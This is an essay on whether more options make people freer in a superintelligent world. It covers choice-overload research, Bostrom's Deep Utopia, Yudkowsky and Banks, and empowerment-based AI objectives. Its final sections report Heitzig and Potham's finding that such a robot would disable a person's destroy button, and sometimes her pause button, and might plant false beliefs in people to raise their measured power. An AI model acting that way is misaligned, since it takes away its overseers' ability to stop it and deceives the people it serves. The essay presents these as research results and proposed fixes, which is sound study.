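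The philosopher J. David Velleman argued in "Against the Right to Die" (1992) that a new option can leave a person worse off by taking away one she already had. Someone invited to dinner can accept or decline, but she can no longer stay at home without having declined. Velleman was concerned with assisted death. A frail patient with no right to die goes on living without having to choose to. Once he has the right, he lives on by choice, and his family may expect him to have reasons. If his reasons don't satisfy them, he may come to feel that he ought to die, and he would have been better off without the option. This is compatible with the axiom that two options offer more freedom than either alone, because the new right doesn't add an option to the old set but changes "living" into "living after refusing to die".

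The economist Thomas Schelling described cases in which having an option exposes a person to threats. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he pointed out that a compulsory secret ballot prevents voters from proving how they voted, so a voter can't sell her vote, but nobody can effectively threaten her over it either. A cashier who doesn't know the combination of the safe has similar protection against robbers.

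A superintelligent regime could create many options of these kinds. If anyone could stop ageing on request, a woman who grew old would be choosing to, and she might have to defend that choice to her children every year. If a clinic could remove grief in an afternoon, a widower's friends might start to ask why he was still mourning. The secrecy that protects voters wouldn't help him, because everyone would know that the clinic was open to him. These harms may be small compared with the benefit of a treatment that saves thousands of lives, but as people's options increase, they may have to justify turning down more of them.

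### The choice-overload experiments

A long list of options might also make choosing so hard that people choose badly, or not at all. The best-known evidence for this is a study by the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000). On two Saturdays they set up a tasting table in an upmarket grocery store, sometimes with six jams and sometimes with 24, and gave everyone who approached a coupon for a dollar off. Collins's *Not the jam study again* reports that 60 per cent of passing customers stopped at the larger display and about 40 per cent at the smaller one. But according to Chou's *The Paradox of Choice*, only 3 per cent of those who stopped at the larger display bought jam, compared with 30 per cent at the smaller one. Of every 100 customers who walked past, then, about two bought jam when the table had 24 jams and 12 when it had six.

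The experiment varied what customers saw but not what they could buy, since the coupon was good for any of the brand's jams in both cases. It also measured sales, and someone who leaves without jam may be no worse off. Satisfaction is a more direct measure of whether people are better off, and *I'm Pro-Choice* (Postrel, 2005) cites a result about chocolate that favours choice. People who ate a chocolate the experimenter had picked were much less satisfied than people who had picked their own.

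In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants and found that a larger assortment had an average effect close to zero. The results varied widely, with more options discouraging people in some experiments and helping them in others, so choice overload could still be serious in particular circumstances. According to OpenJDM's *Option Paralysis*, people don't suffer from overload when they already have a favourite or when one option is clearly the best, and familiarity with the choice can also protect them.

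In a 2015 meta-analysis of 99 results from 7,202 participants, Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman looked for the circumstances that produce choice overload. They found that extra options were more likely to cause overload when the options were hard to compare, the task was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or they were trying to decide with little effort.

A much larger experiment took place on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba in 2020. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* reports that researchers studied more than 1.6 million customers who had asked a seller about a product but hadn't bought it within five minutes. Each received a message showing that product, either alone or with one, two or three similar ones. Customers who saw two products were the most likely to click and to buy. Purchases fell when customers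 saw three or four, and about two-thirds of the fall came from people who didn't start a new search. The decline was greater for expensive products and during the working week. The experiment differed in design from the jam study but had the same limitation as evidence about freedom, because every customer could still buy anything on the platform.

These experiments give some reason to worry about choices between life plans, though no reason to expect that people with more options will usually be unhappy. Plans for a whole life are unfamiliar and hard to compare, and people are often unsure what they want from them. Choice overload is most likely under these conditions.

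### A thousand times as many options

The jam study multiplied a display by four, so it is weak evidence about the effect of multiplying a person's options by a thousand. Arithmetic gives a better idea of the difficulty. Someone who spends an hour considering each life plan needs 16 hours for 16 plans and about eight years of full-time work for 16,000.

Whether the search is worth it depends on how much the plans differ in value. Suppose that each plan is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, independently of the others. The best of 16 plans is then worth 94 on average, and the best of 16,000 about 99.99, so the longer list gains her less than six points. But if a few plans are far better than the rest, as may be true of careers and marriages, she could gain much more. Suppose that each time a value is doubled, only a quarter as many plans are worth at least that much. The best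 of 16,000 plans is then worth about 31 times as much as the best of 16, so the longer list is well worth having if something could search it for her.

She could never find many of the 16,000 plans unaided, so it isn't obvious that they count as options. Suppose she faces a locked safe with a six-digit combination. She is physically able to dial the right number, but if she doesn't know it, her chance of opening the safe on the first try is one in a million. Côté's measure depends on the chance of success, so it gives opening the safe almost no weight. If someone tells her the number, the weight rises to nearly 1. Likewise, a plan she can find only with help is an option for as long as she has that help.

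She also has to understand what she is choosing, though not in every detail. Patients can choose an operation without knowing how the surgeon will perform it, provided they understand what it is likely to do to them. But suppose a system offers her a way of life so strange that even the system's best explanation leaves her with only a name and an assurance that she will be glad she chose it. She could say yes, but only because she trusts the system. She would have the same reason to choose any other plan of that kind, so a thousand such plans would give her little more choice than one.

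In the town where each adult has 1,024 plans, suppose an adult can find and understand 16 of them alone and another 240 with a guide's help. She cannot understand the other 768, however well the guide explains them. The regime would report that she had 10 bits of choice, but she would have about 8 bits with the guide and 4 without it.

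## Do choices still matter when machines can do everything better?

A person who understands all her options and can take any of them may still think that what she does makes no difference, because a machine could get her the same result faster and better. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asked what would give life meaning in that situation. He explained in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), that he had set aside the problems of aligning and governing AI to ask what people would do once those problems were solved.

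### Work, effort, body and mind

Bostrom begins with paid work. If machines do nearly every job better and more cheaply, hardly anyone has a reason to hire a person. This is true even if people still want things they don't have. Two billionaires can't both own the longest yacht in the world, however rich they become, but neither could get a longer one by working, because nobody would pay for his labour. Greater wealth alone has not ended paid work. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that people would become four to eight times richer and scarcely need to work. Bostrom estimates that they work perhaps 25 per cent less and have taken most of the gain as consumption.

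In *Deep Utopia*, according to Hammerton's (2024) review of the same title, Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy". He thinks people could cope with it if their culture taught them to enjoy hobbies, the arts, nature and conversation.

Someone without a job still exercises, studies, decorates her home and comforts her friends. "Deep redundancy" begins when machines do these things better too. Microscopic robots could train her body while she sleeps, and an AI could edit her brain to give her a new skill. Her friends might prefer to take their troubles to a machine. Bostrom calls this world post-instrumental, because nobody needs to do anything as a means to something else. He compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts in shape, and wonders what would hold a human life in shape without those needs.

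In the last step, the body and mind become "plastic", meaning that people can change them at will. Someone who finds an easy life empty could remove that feeling. Scott Alexander therefore concluded in *Book Review*, an essay on *Deep Utopia*, that boredom is not the real difficulty. People could feel that their lives were meaningful, but some would worry that the feeling was false.

This step also reduces the number of options a person needs. A long list helps someone who has to find a life that suits her, but if she can alter herself to suit any life, she can be content with the first one on the list.

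### What depends on a choice

Suppose a woman wants to speak Portuguese. Today, she has to decide to learn it and then study for years. In a post-instrumental world, she only has to decide. She could also be speaking Welsh and Japanese by the same evening, so she has far more options than before and still determines which languages she speaks. But her success no longer depends on whether she is patient or hard-working. If machines also translate perfectly for everyone, her decision matters little too, because speaking Portuguese will give her little that she would otherwise lack.

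Counting her options, or measuring them in bits, would show only a gain. Neither measure includes how much of herself she has to put into an outcome or how much difference her contribution makes.

### What would still be worth doing

Some things are good whether or not anyone needs them. Bostrom starts with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly, and adds the contemplation of beauty, truth and goodness. People might run out of profound truths, but in a passage that Alexander quotes, Bostrom suggests that someone's 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on their 200th birthday, may be as good as one they drank a century earlier. He also expects people to notice "quiet values", such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape, which urgent problems now hide.

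People could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer wants to get the ball in the hole, but only by hitting it with a club. People could adopt goals that count as achieved only if no machine helps. This would give them something difficult to do, though nothing outside the game would depend on whether they succeeded.

Bostrom's third reply is that some purposes require a particular person's effort. If Anna cares about Ben, and Ben wants her to sing at his wedding, she can't satisfy him by sending a machine with a better voice. Bostrom admits that bare examples like this are a bit contrived, but he thinks many relationships and traditions have the same structure. A community that built robots to perform its rituals would not have kept its tradition going. The Independent reports another of his examples, a gift made by hand to express the giver's feelings for the recipient.

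This reply goes further than the golf example because what Anna does affects something outside the activity, namely whether another person gets his wish. But it works only as long as people want things from each other. Bostrom thinks AI companions could become more appealing than many human ones, and a child who grew up with a patient, funny machine might want it to read the bedtime story instead of her father. In a plastic world, Ben could also remove his wish to hear Anna sing. People would have to choose to keep needing each other, and Alexander finds it gimmicky to do this deliberately, for example by pledging to be sad unless someone else climbs Everest.

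Even if people kept such purposes, most of what they did wouldn't make their lives meaningful under the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory. According to Hammerton, the theory requires a meaningful life to produce value in the world, which redundant effort doesn't do. Bostrom answers that a person can also orient herself towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and he asks why that isn't enough. Hammerton accepts that this is one plausible theory of meaning, but objects that Bostrom neither defends it against its rivals nor explains how much pleasure would make up for how much lost meaning.

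### Training for a race

Suppose a woman wants to run a marathon in under four hours and needs a year of training to do it. When machines take over paid work, she gains time to train and loses nothing.

Suppose a woman plans to spend a year training for a race, but microscopic robots can prepare her body overnight. If she only wants a strong heart or a fast time, the training is now pointless. The robots can't do the training for her if that is how she wants to get there, but she will have to refuse their help every cold morning for a year.

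Once machines can reshape her mind too, they can give her the pride, and even a false memory of the training, without her doing any of it. The only thing they can't supply is the fact that she did it. That fact may matter more if someone else cares about it, for example if she and her brother are running in memory of their father, who ran the same course every spring.

Alexander doubts that sport would survive. He imagines a computer that can predict from a weightlifter's genes and training plan exactly how much he will lift in a year. Only a few people would have the genes to compete, and one of them would lose because he missed a session for his mother's funeral. A similar computer might predict on the first day that the runner will finish in 3 hours 52 minutes. That would remove the suspense, but she would still have to train, because the forecast accounts for her training. If she were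 going to give up in March, the predicted time would be slower.

Alexander's other objection is harder to answer. Once people can choose their bodies, someone has to decide which bodies are fair in competition, and most sporting "talent" may consist of exploiting that definition of fairness.

Some people may feel that a climb or a race doesn't count without real danger. Bostrom briefly suggests zones where no machine would come to the rescue. Alexander asks what should happen to a climber who falls into a crevasse there and shouts that she regrets her choice. If the machines save her, she was never in the danger she wanted. If they don't, a society that could easily have saved her lets her die because of a decision she has taken back.

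### Help that leaves nothing to decide

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had considered a different loss fifteen years earlier. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), he described help as one agent pushing another's future in roughly the direction the other is already pushing it. Human helpers can't control the details, so they leave plenty for the person to decide, but a superintelligence might leave nothing. It might also be so reliable that people stopped trying, like some heirs to hundred-million-dollar trust funds. Yudkowsky rejected hiding how reliable the help was, because people want to steer their own lives, not merely believe that they do.

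In his main example, an AI predicts that a woman will earn $999,750 by her own work. Its goal is for her to end up with at least $1,000,000, so it gives her $250 and leaves. On one view, she made 99.975 per cent of the money, but on the other, her work made no difference, because the AI would have given her the whole million if it had predicted that she would do nothing. A flat gift of $1,000,000 would be 4,000 times as large but would leave more up to her.

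| Her effort | Earnings | Total if the AI tops her up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives her a flat $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Half | $499,875 | $1,000,000 | $1,499,875 |
| Full | $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The obvious objection is that the AI has already left, so if the woman stopped working now, she would have $250. Yudkowsky's reply draws on Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about a highly reliable predictor. A player can take a closed box alone or also take a second box that certainly contains a smaller sum. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. People who would take only the closed box reason as if the prediction depended on their decision. By the same reasoning, if the woman had decided to be idle, her gift would have been larger. Someone who treats the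 gift as fixed will instead say that her work mattered. One reader suggested asking whether the final outcomes would differ in proportion to her effort, which they do with the flat gift but not with the top-up.

In Bostrom's world, the woman who wants Portuguese gets whatever language she asks for, whereas the woman in Yudkowsky's example gets the total the AI has chosen, even if she would have chosen the same one. Measuring in bits does capture this second loss, because under the top-up she can bring about only one total.

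Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence improve the rules of the world and otherwise leave people alone. The rules would be stable and simple enough for people to understand and use. Engineers can design aeroplanes around gravity, for example, because they know it makes no exceptions. He took the idea from law, where judges follow precedent partly so that people can predict the consequences of their actions. A reader worried that rules complicated enough to make life better might need an intelligence to apply them, which would put people back under the control of an alien mind.

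### The Culture

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined a society with many of the features Bostrom describes. In the Culture, a civilisation of thirty trillion people, machines meet every material need and superintelligent Minds run the starships and many of the artificial worlds. Banks wrote in *A few notes on The Culture* that the ships don't need their human occupants, whose status is "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

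In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky objected that the Minds have replaced the humans as the main characters. He compared them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who defeats the White Witch while the four children who are supposed to help him merely accompany him. People in the Culture ask a Mind for what they want and receive it. They play very complicated games, but the results have no lasting effect on their lives, and they don't seem to get any smarter in four hundred years.

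Yudkowsky asked readers whether they would prefer the same health, wealth and freedom without more powerful minds around them. He would have liked people to increase their own intelligence gradually and then decide which other minds to create. One reader replied that somebody would want to become a Mind immediately and could then make everyone else's efforts unnecessary.

Another reader thought that the Minds might need people, because two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. A third reader replied with an example in which a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets a year, and a human can make one widget or one gadget. Together they can make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. But if the resources that support the human could support a second Mind, the two Minds could make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. Trade therefore protects human work only while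 there is some limit on building more machines.

Banks wrote that people hate to feel exploited but also hate to feel useless, and that a stable civilisation has to balance freedom against the need to contribute. In the Culture, work is indistinguishable from play, and machines let people do as much of the supervising as they want. Nothing is compulsory. Any citizen can call a vote on any issue, and before one war, ships and habitats voted on whether to fight. The minority declared itself neutral, and much of it never rejoined. On Banks's account, some of his characters' decisions have enormous consequences, even though machines usually carry them out.

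In an interview with Roberts (2014), Banks explained that people in the Culture make art because they enjoy it and find it fulfilling, not to prove how brilliant they are, since they know almost any Mind could do it better. He also thought technology in the Culture is at people's command because nobody has to work to avoid starving.

He conceded that pleasure alone would leave people feeling slightly empty. They also need the good works of Contact, the part of the Culture that deals with other civilisations and sometimes intervenes to help them. He told Roberts that, at its worst, this work resembles the lady of the manor taking a basket of food to poor villagers, except that the Culture did not cause the poverty.

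Yudkowsky found the good works unconvincing. If life in the Culture isn't good enough without them, he argued, people should change that life, and in any case the Minds could do the work better and faster. *The Culture novels as a dystopia* similarly argues that the Minds could create agents more effective than any human agent in the novels.

Banks's defence works better for art than for Contact. A painter can enjoy painting a picture that a Mind would have painted better, and nobody is worse off. But someone who insists on rescuing a stranger herself, when a Mind could do it sooner, makes the stranger wait in order to feel useful. Yudkowsky made the same distinction in *Free to Optimize*, saying he wouldn't care whether he or an AI cured cancer, as long as somebody did.

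### Would anyone live in a solved world?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that people will ever face the problem as Bostrom describes it. He thinks people like us are unlikely to stay rich, peaceful and in full control for long in a world with far more capable creatures, and he is more interested in what those creatures would do. He also thinks Bostrom has asked what would satisfy people much like Bostrom himself. Someone who cares most about honour, conquest or having countless descendants would find much less in the book.

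Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* questions whether humans would keep their present desires, since people who could change their nature would want to. Both objections cast doubt on how long Bostrom's problem would last. But the first people to live in such a world would still have today's desires and would have to decide which to keep.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) that a world whose problems had all been solved would not stay that way. Some goods are scarce by nature, such as first place in a contest or control over other people. Competition would also return as soon as one kind of being began to copy itself and pass on its traits. Even if its descendants could use nearly all the energy in a region expanding at almost the speed of light, that energy would be finite, and they would eventually compete for it.

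Such a world would contain plenty to strive for, but superintelligences would do most of the striving. A person whose machine is competing for a piece of land has a stake in the result, but may have no more power to affect it than Bostrom's billionaire has to earn a longer yacht.

### If every machine obeyed

A perfectly obedient machine would do only what its user asked. It would not top up anyone's earnings unasked or use people as pawns, as the Minds sometimes do in Banks's novels. But deep redundancy would remain, because machines that reliably carry out every request make effort unnecessary. People might also rely on them so much that they stopped trying.

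Even if machines obeyed people, one person's orders could conflict over time. The runner could order her machine in January to refuse her any shortcut until the race. If she then asked for one in November, the machine would have to disobey one of the two orders. The climber's rescuers face the same problem at the crevasse.

Restricting one's own machine also wouldn't prevent losses that come from other people's choices. A man who told his machine not to give advice couldn't stop his friends from preferring their machines to him.

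Alexander notes that Bostrom hardly discusses politics, which many philosophers have considered the most human activity. Even in a world without scarcity, people would have to decide whether to allow zones where those who fall really die. Obedient machines couldn't settle this, because citizens would give them conflicting orders. The choice would have real consequences for everyone, if people still had the power to make it.

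## Could a machine be built to enlarge people's choices?

A machine could have the standing aim of widening what a person can do, whatever she wants, rather than waiting for her orders. It might unlock a door, teach her a skill or move out of her way, and then leave the choice to her. Researchers have built small versions, for which they had to define "more choice" as a number that a computer can increase.

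Most work on helpful machines relies instead on goal inference, in which the machine watches what a person does, works out what she wants and helps her get it. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) point out that this fails if people act against their own aims, or if the true goal is not among those the machine considers. They imagine a robot that operates four doors, A to D. A person is heading for C, but the robot guesses B and opens only that one. A robot that tried to widen her choices would open both B and C without having to guess her goal. It would leave A and D shut, because A is too small for her to get through and D leads to the same place as C.

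### Empowerment

The number such a robot tries to raise is called empowerment. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, borrowing the idea of channel capacity from communication theory. A channel's capacity is the largest amount of information that a sender can reliably get through it. Here the sender is a person, her messages are her actions, and the channel is the world, which turns what she does now into what is true later:

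empowerment = the maximum of [H(later state) − H(later state, given her actions)]

H stands for uncertainty, measured in bits. The first term is how unsure an observer would be about the outcome, and the second is how unsure the observer would remain after learning what she did. The difference measures how much her actions determine the outcome. The maximum is taken over every way she could mix her actions, so empowerment depends on what she could do rather than what she usually does.

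Suppose a woman in a hall tries one of four doors, each of which leads to a different room. If all the doors work and she is equally likely to try any of them, an observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about where she will end up. Learning which door she tried removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If all four doors jam, she stays in the hall whatever she does, and her empowerment is zero. If two jam, she can end up in either of two rooms or still in the hall, and these three possible outcomes give her an empowerment of about 1.6 bits.

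If only one door jams, her empowerment is still 2 bits, because staying in the hall counts as a fourth outcome. Channel capacity measures control over outcomes, whether or not anyone would want them.

### Two approximations

Channel capacity is very hard to compute in any complicated situation, so Du and colleagues used a substitute. Their program simulates random sequences of actions and measures how spread out the final states are.

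They first tested both the full measure and the substitute on a small grid, where a simulated person was trapped by blocks too heavy for her to move. An assistant could move the blocks but didn't know which square she wanted to reach. When four blocks surrounded her in the middle of the grid, an assistant that inferred her goal from two candidates, one of them correct, succeeded in all 100 trials. It succeeded in 55 per cent when the correct goal was missing from its list, and in 50 per cent when it treated every square as a possible goal. It failed by putting a block on the square she wanted, after which she waited beside the block and gave the assistant no new information. The assistant that maximized empowerment always succeeded, but she took 4.8 steps on average to reach her goal, compared with 2.6 when the assistant could infer the goal from a short list that included it.

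Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could override their controls. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time when the copilot's training rewarded a wide spread of possible positions, and 17 per cent when it didn't. Both copilots also earned rewards for landing, so the experiment tested empowerment only as an addition to an ordinary goal. Players rated their control higher on average with the empowering copilot, but the difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions.

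When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and made the lander hover, since a hovering lander can still go almost anywhere and a landed one can't. Making a choice closes off other options, so a machine designed only to keep options open has an incentive to stop people from choosing.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) made the approach work in more complicated settings. Its measure, "effective empowerment", uses the person's actual behaviour instead of the best possible mix of actions. One neural network learns which future states are likely, given the current situation and the actions of the person and the assistant. A second does the same without the person's action. The assistant's reward is based on how much the two networks' predictions differ, because a larger difference means that the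 person's action has more effect on what happens next.

On grids with more blocks, the earlier method did worse than an assistant that moved at random, while the new one did much better. Another test used Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare meals together. In a cramped kitchen, the new method scored 91, the earlier method 5 and a random assistant 69. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the new method scored 8.4, the earlier method 5.7 and the random assistant 6.0. The other cook was a program trained to imitate human players, so these results don't show how real people would fare.

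Myers and colleagues also proved that if the assistant looks far enough ahead, a person's average reward, which measures how well she gets what she wants, is at least a constant times the square root of her effective empowerment. The proof assumes that she can eventually reach any state and that her aims are spread evenly over all possible aims, so it guarantees nothing for a particular person with a particular aim. Having a baby, for example, limits where parents can go on holiday, and Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant shouldn't hinder people from having children for that reason.

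Using actual behaviour also has a drawback. A woman who always tries the third door has an effective empowerment of zero even if all four doors work, because her action is completely predictable. The calculation avoids this only if it averages over many aims she might have. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) showed that helping one user can take power away from a bystander, so it also matters whom the machine empowers.

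### Counting attainable goals

The most developed proposal measures people's power by their ability to attain goals instead of their control over states of the world. Heitzig and Potham set out such a measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and derived a revised version from axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They object that channel capacity has no clear connection with attaining goals and treats people as if they never made mistakes.

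The robot has a model of how the world works and of how a person would behave if she had a given goal. A goal is a set of states of the world in which she would have what she wanted. The robot goes through a long list of possible goals and estimates how likely she would be to attain each one if she wanted it, without ever trying to find out which goal she actually has.

The estimate for one goal is her capability, C. If she has already attained the goal, C is 1. If not, C is its average value one step later, multiplied by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. So C is the probability that she attains the goal, reduced a little for every step she has to wait. With γ = 0.99, a 90 per cent chance of attaining a goal in exactly ten steps gives C = 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.81.

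Six axioms lead most of the way to this formula:

- Consequentialism: C depends only on the probabilities of what will happen, averaged over the goals other people might have.
- Zero grounding: C is zero if, and only if, she has no chance of attaining the goal.
- Upper bound: C is 1 if she has attained the goal and less than 1 otherwise, since a goal may lose its relevance while she waits.
- Recursion: before then, C depends only on how likely she is to have each level of capability one step later.
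- Monotonicity: C rises smoothly as those prospects improve.
- Independence: a prospect that two situations share doesn't affect which of them ranks higher.

Heitzig and Potham proved that any measure satisfying these axioms must be an increasing function of some average of later capability. They chose a plain average and a constant discount, which the axioms don't require, because these are the simplest possibilities. They call the choice pragmatic.

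A person's individual power, I, combines her capabilities for all the goals on the list:

I = log₂ (sum of C^ζ over all possible goals)

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1. Seven more axioms produce this formula, and each contributes something to it.

| Axiom | What it requires | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Only how attainable the goals are matters, not which goals they are | The same formula for every goal |
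| Monotonicity | Power rises smoothly when any goal becomes more attainable | No measure that looks only at the best option |
| Independence | A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect their ranking | A sum over goals, together with the two axioms above |
| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal with C = 0 changes nothing | No credit for a longer list of impossible goals |
| Reliability preference | Power rises if a likely goal becomes more likely and an unlikely one becomes less likely by the same amount | An exponent above 1 |
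| Delay invariance | Delaying every goal equally doesn't change the ranking | Each term is a power of C |
| Additivity | Power over two situations that don't affect each other adds up | The logarithm |

These axioms settle everything except the value of ζ and the unit of measurement. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. A person who can choose any one of k goals and be certain of achieving it then has log₂ k bits of power. If chance alone decides which of the k goals is achieved, she has −log₂ k bits.

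The exponent's effect appears when the four doors become unreliable. In the table below, each place where the woman might end up counts as one goal, and she is assumed to make no mistakes and lose nothing by waiting.

| The doors | Empowerment in bits | Individual power in bits, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All four work | 2 | 2 |
| Two jam | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| All four jam | 0 | 0 |
| Each opens half the time | 1 | 0.3 |
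| Each opens onto a room picked at random | 0 | −2 |

The two measures agree when the result of each action is certain. When the doors open only half the time, individual power falls much further than empowerment. When every door leads to a random room, individual power is negative, while empowerment is zero, the same as when all the doors jam.

If people are certain to be able to achieve every goal, the formula only counts goals, so it has the weakness that Pattanaik and Xu found in counting options. A robot whose list had a separate goal for each colour of front door would credit people with more power than one that ignored colour. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals could distort the measure, or that someone could manipulate it. They consider making every state of the world a goal, but then the measure depends on how finely the robot's model divides up the world. They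 also worry about "wishful thinking", in which training gives the robot a convenient but inaccurate model of people. They call for outsiders to try to make the whole design fail.

### The best length for a menu

In the invented town, having 1,024 life plans is better than having 16 if people always pick the plan they want. Heitzig and Potham's measure doesn't assume that they do, and under it 1,024 plans can score lower than 16.

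In their example, a robot decides how many items to put on a menu, and each item fulfils a different goal. The person tends to pick the item she wants but sometimes makes a mistake. A number β describes how well she chooses. The item she wants gets a weight of e^β, where e is about 2.718, and every other item gets a weight of 1, so with k items she picks the right one with probability

e^β ÷ (e^β + k − 1)

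If β = 3, the weight of the right item is about 20. From a menu of two items, she picks the one she wants 95 per cent of the time. From a menu of 100, she picks it only 17 per cent of the time, because 99 small chances of a mistake add up. Longer menus therefore put more goals within her reach but make each one less likely. Her power is greatest when

k ≈ (e^β − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1)

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 items.

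| Items on the menu | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Bits if she made no mistakes | Individual power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 57% | 4 | 2.4 |
| 19 | 53% | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 17% | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 1,024 | 2% | 10 | −1.4 |

By this measure, an adult in the town who chose this way would lose nearly four bits of power if the number of her plans rose from 16 to 1,024. A menu with more than about 364 items would leave her with less power than a menu with one.

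The formula follows from its assumptions, but it pessimistically assumes that every unwanted item is equally tempting and that each one adds to the risk of a mistake. Real people can sort or search a list, and the experiments on choice overload found an average effect close to zero.

The "best" menu is also a strange ideal, since the person gets what she wants only slightly more than half the time. This comes from setting ζ at 2. Setting it at 3 would shorten the menu to about ten items and raise her chance of success to about 70 per cent. The argument for 2 was that it makes the scale symmetrical, which is no reason to think people would prefer the longer menu.

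A robot could also raise her power by helping her choose better. If β rose from 3 to 7, the best menu would have nearly 1,100 items. Heitzig and Potham allow β to vary with the situation, which would give the robot a reason to put people in situations where they choose well.

### The locked door

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version of their measure in one small simulated world. A person wanted to reach a green square but was stuck behind a locked door she couldn't open. The robot did not know about the green square and treated every open square as a possible goal.

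In the first of two training phases, the program learned, for each square, how a person would move if she wanted to reach it. In the second, the robot learned by trial and error which of its actions gave her more power. It favoured actions with higher scores but didn't always take the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham included this precaution because their measure might miss something important about power, and a robot that pushed the measure as high as possible could seriously damage whatever the measure missed.

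In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then get out of the way so that the person could pass. It learned these steps because they let her reach squares she couldn't reach before, although none of them was rewarded separately.

This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour without any guess about what the person wants. But the person was simulated, the map was tiny, and opening the door left nobody worse off. The robot never had to deal with someone who wanted to close off her own options. Heitzig and Potham also describe a way to train the robot with neural networks in larger worlds, but they aren't certain that its second phase would settle on a stable policy.

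### What the robot would do

Most of the other predictions come from calculations about invented games with one person and a few possible actions. In one game, a person can order a robot to do task A or task B, but she gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time. The robot decides in advance how many times she must give the same order before it acts. If her orders differ, she starts again.

If the robot acts on the first order, her capability for either task is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm once, her capability rises to 0.96, and the chance that it does the wrong task falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. A second confirmation lowers her capability slightly, because the extra delay reduces it by more than the extra accuracy raises it. So Heitzig and Potham predict that the robot will ask once. In 2025, they predicted that it would ask twice, because their calculation didn't apply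 a discount for the time taken by the final, successful round.

In both versions, the robot considers only the power she has at that moment. A more patient robot would ask more often, since every delay also keeps her decision open longer. But it would eventually obey, because a goal she could never reach would add nothing to her power. An objective based on reaching goals therefore gives the robot a reason to let people act, which the hovering copilot lacked.

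Heitzig and Potham also predict that the robot would make binding commitments. In their example, a person has two buttons and wants either task A or task B. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to the labels, she can get whichever task she wants, which gives her 1 bit of power. If it does task A without asking, she has zero bits. If it leaves the buttons unlabelled, she has to guess, and with ζ = 2 her power is minus 1 bit.

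They proved a more general result for a perfectly rational person and a robot that always takes the best action. The robot can do no better than to commit at the outset to the policy it would have followed anyway, because the person can then plan around it. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to follow stable, simple rules for much the same reason. In practice, the policy might be far too complicated to explain, and the robot would have to decide which parts to communicate.

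The predictions about switching the robot off are less reassuring. In another game, a person can press one button to pause the robot and another to destroy it, and the robot can disable either or both. For most of the values considered, it disables only the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently deprive the person of its help. In the 2025 version, a person who can attain the equivalent of 100 goals with the robot's help has a 1 per cent chance of pressing each button at every step. The robot disables both buttons only if she could attain about one goal without it.

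People who can do almost nothing without the robot are therefore the least able to pause it. The more a superintelligence did for people, the more of them might be in that position. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it may break down or turn against people, which would give it a reason to keep them from depending on it.

The robot would also withhold some options. Suppose it could give a person a pill that would put her into a permanent coma. The pill would add one option, but taking it would end nearly all the others. If she could otherwise attain the equivalent of 100 goals, a robot whose objective was her future power would give her the pill only if the chance of her taking it at any step was below about one in a million. Many people would approve of that, but the same objective would also count against other irreversible decisions that close off many options, such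 as taking a religious vow or giving away a fortune.

Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to follow social norms, such as driving on the same side of the road as everyone else, because people achieve more of their goals when others behave as they expect. In the 2026 paper, they present this as a hypothesis without formal analysis and give two warnings. They had worked out an example of each in 2025.

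### False beliefs and leftover switches

The first warning is that the robot might deceive people to empower them. In the example, two perfectly rational people each have one goal and must decide whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each has a 75 per cent chance of success. If only one cooperates, that person has a 33 per cent chance and the other is certain to succeed. If neither cooperates, each has a 17 per cent chance.

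Someone who expects the other person to refuse does better by cooperating, which gives a 33 per cent chance of success rather than 17. If both have accurate beliefs, one of them cooperates and the other takes advantage. But if the robot makes each falsely believe that the other will refuse, both cooperate, and each has a 75 per cent chance. The robot's objective gives extra weight to the person with less power, so it favours the lie, even though the person who would otherwise have been certain of success is worse off. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the robot for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts.

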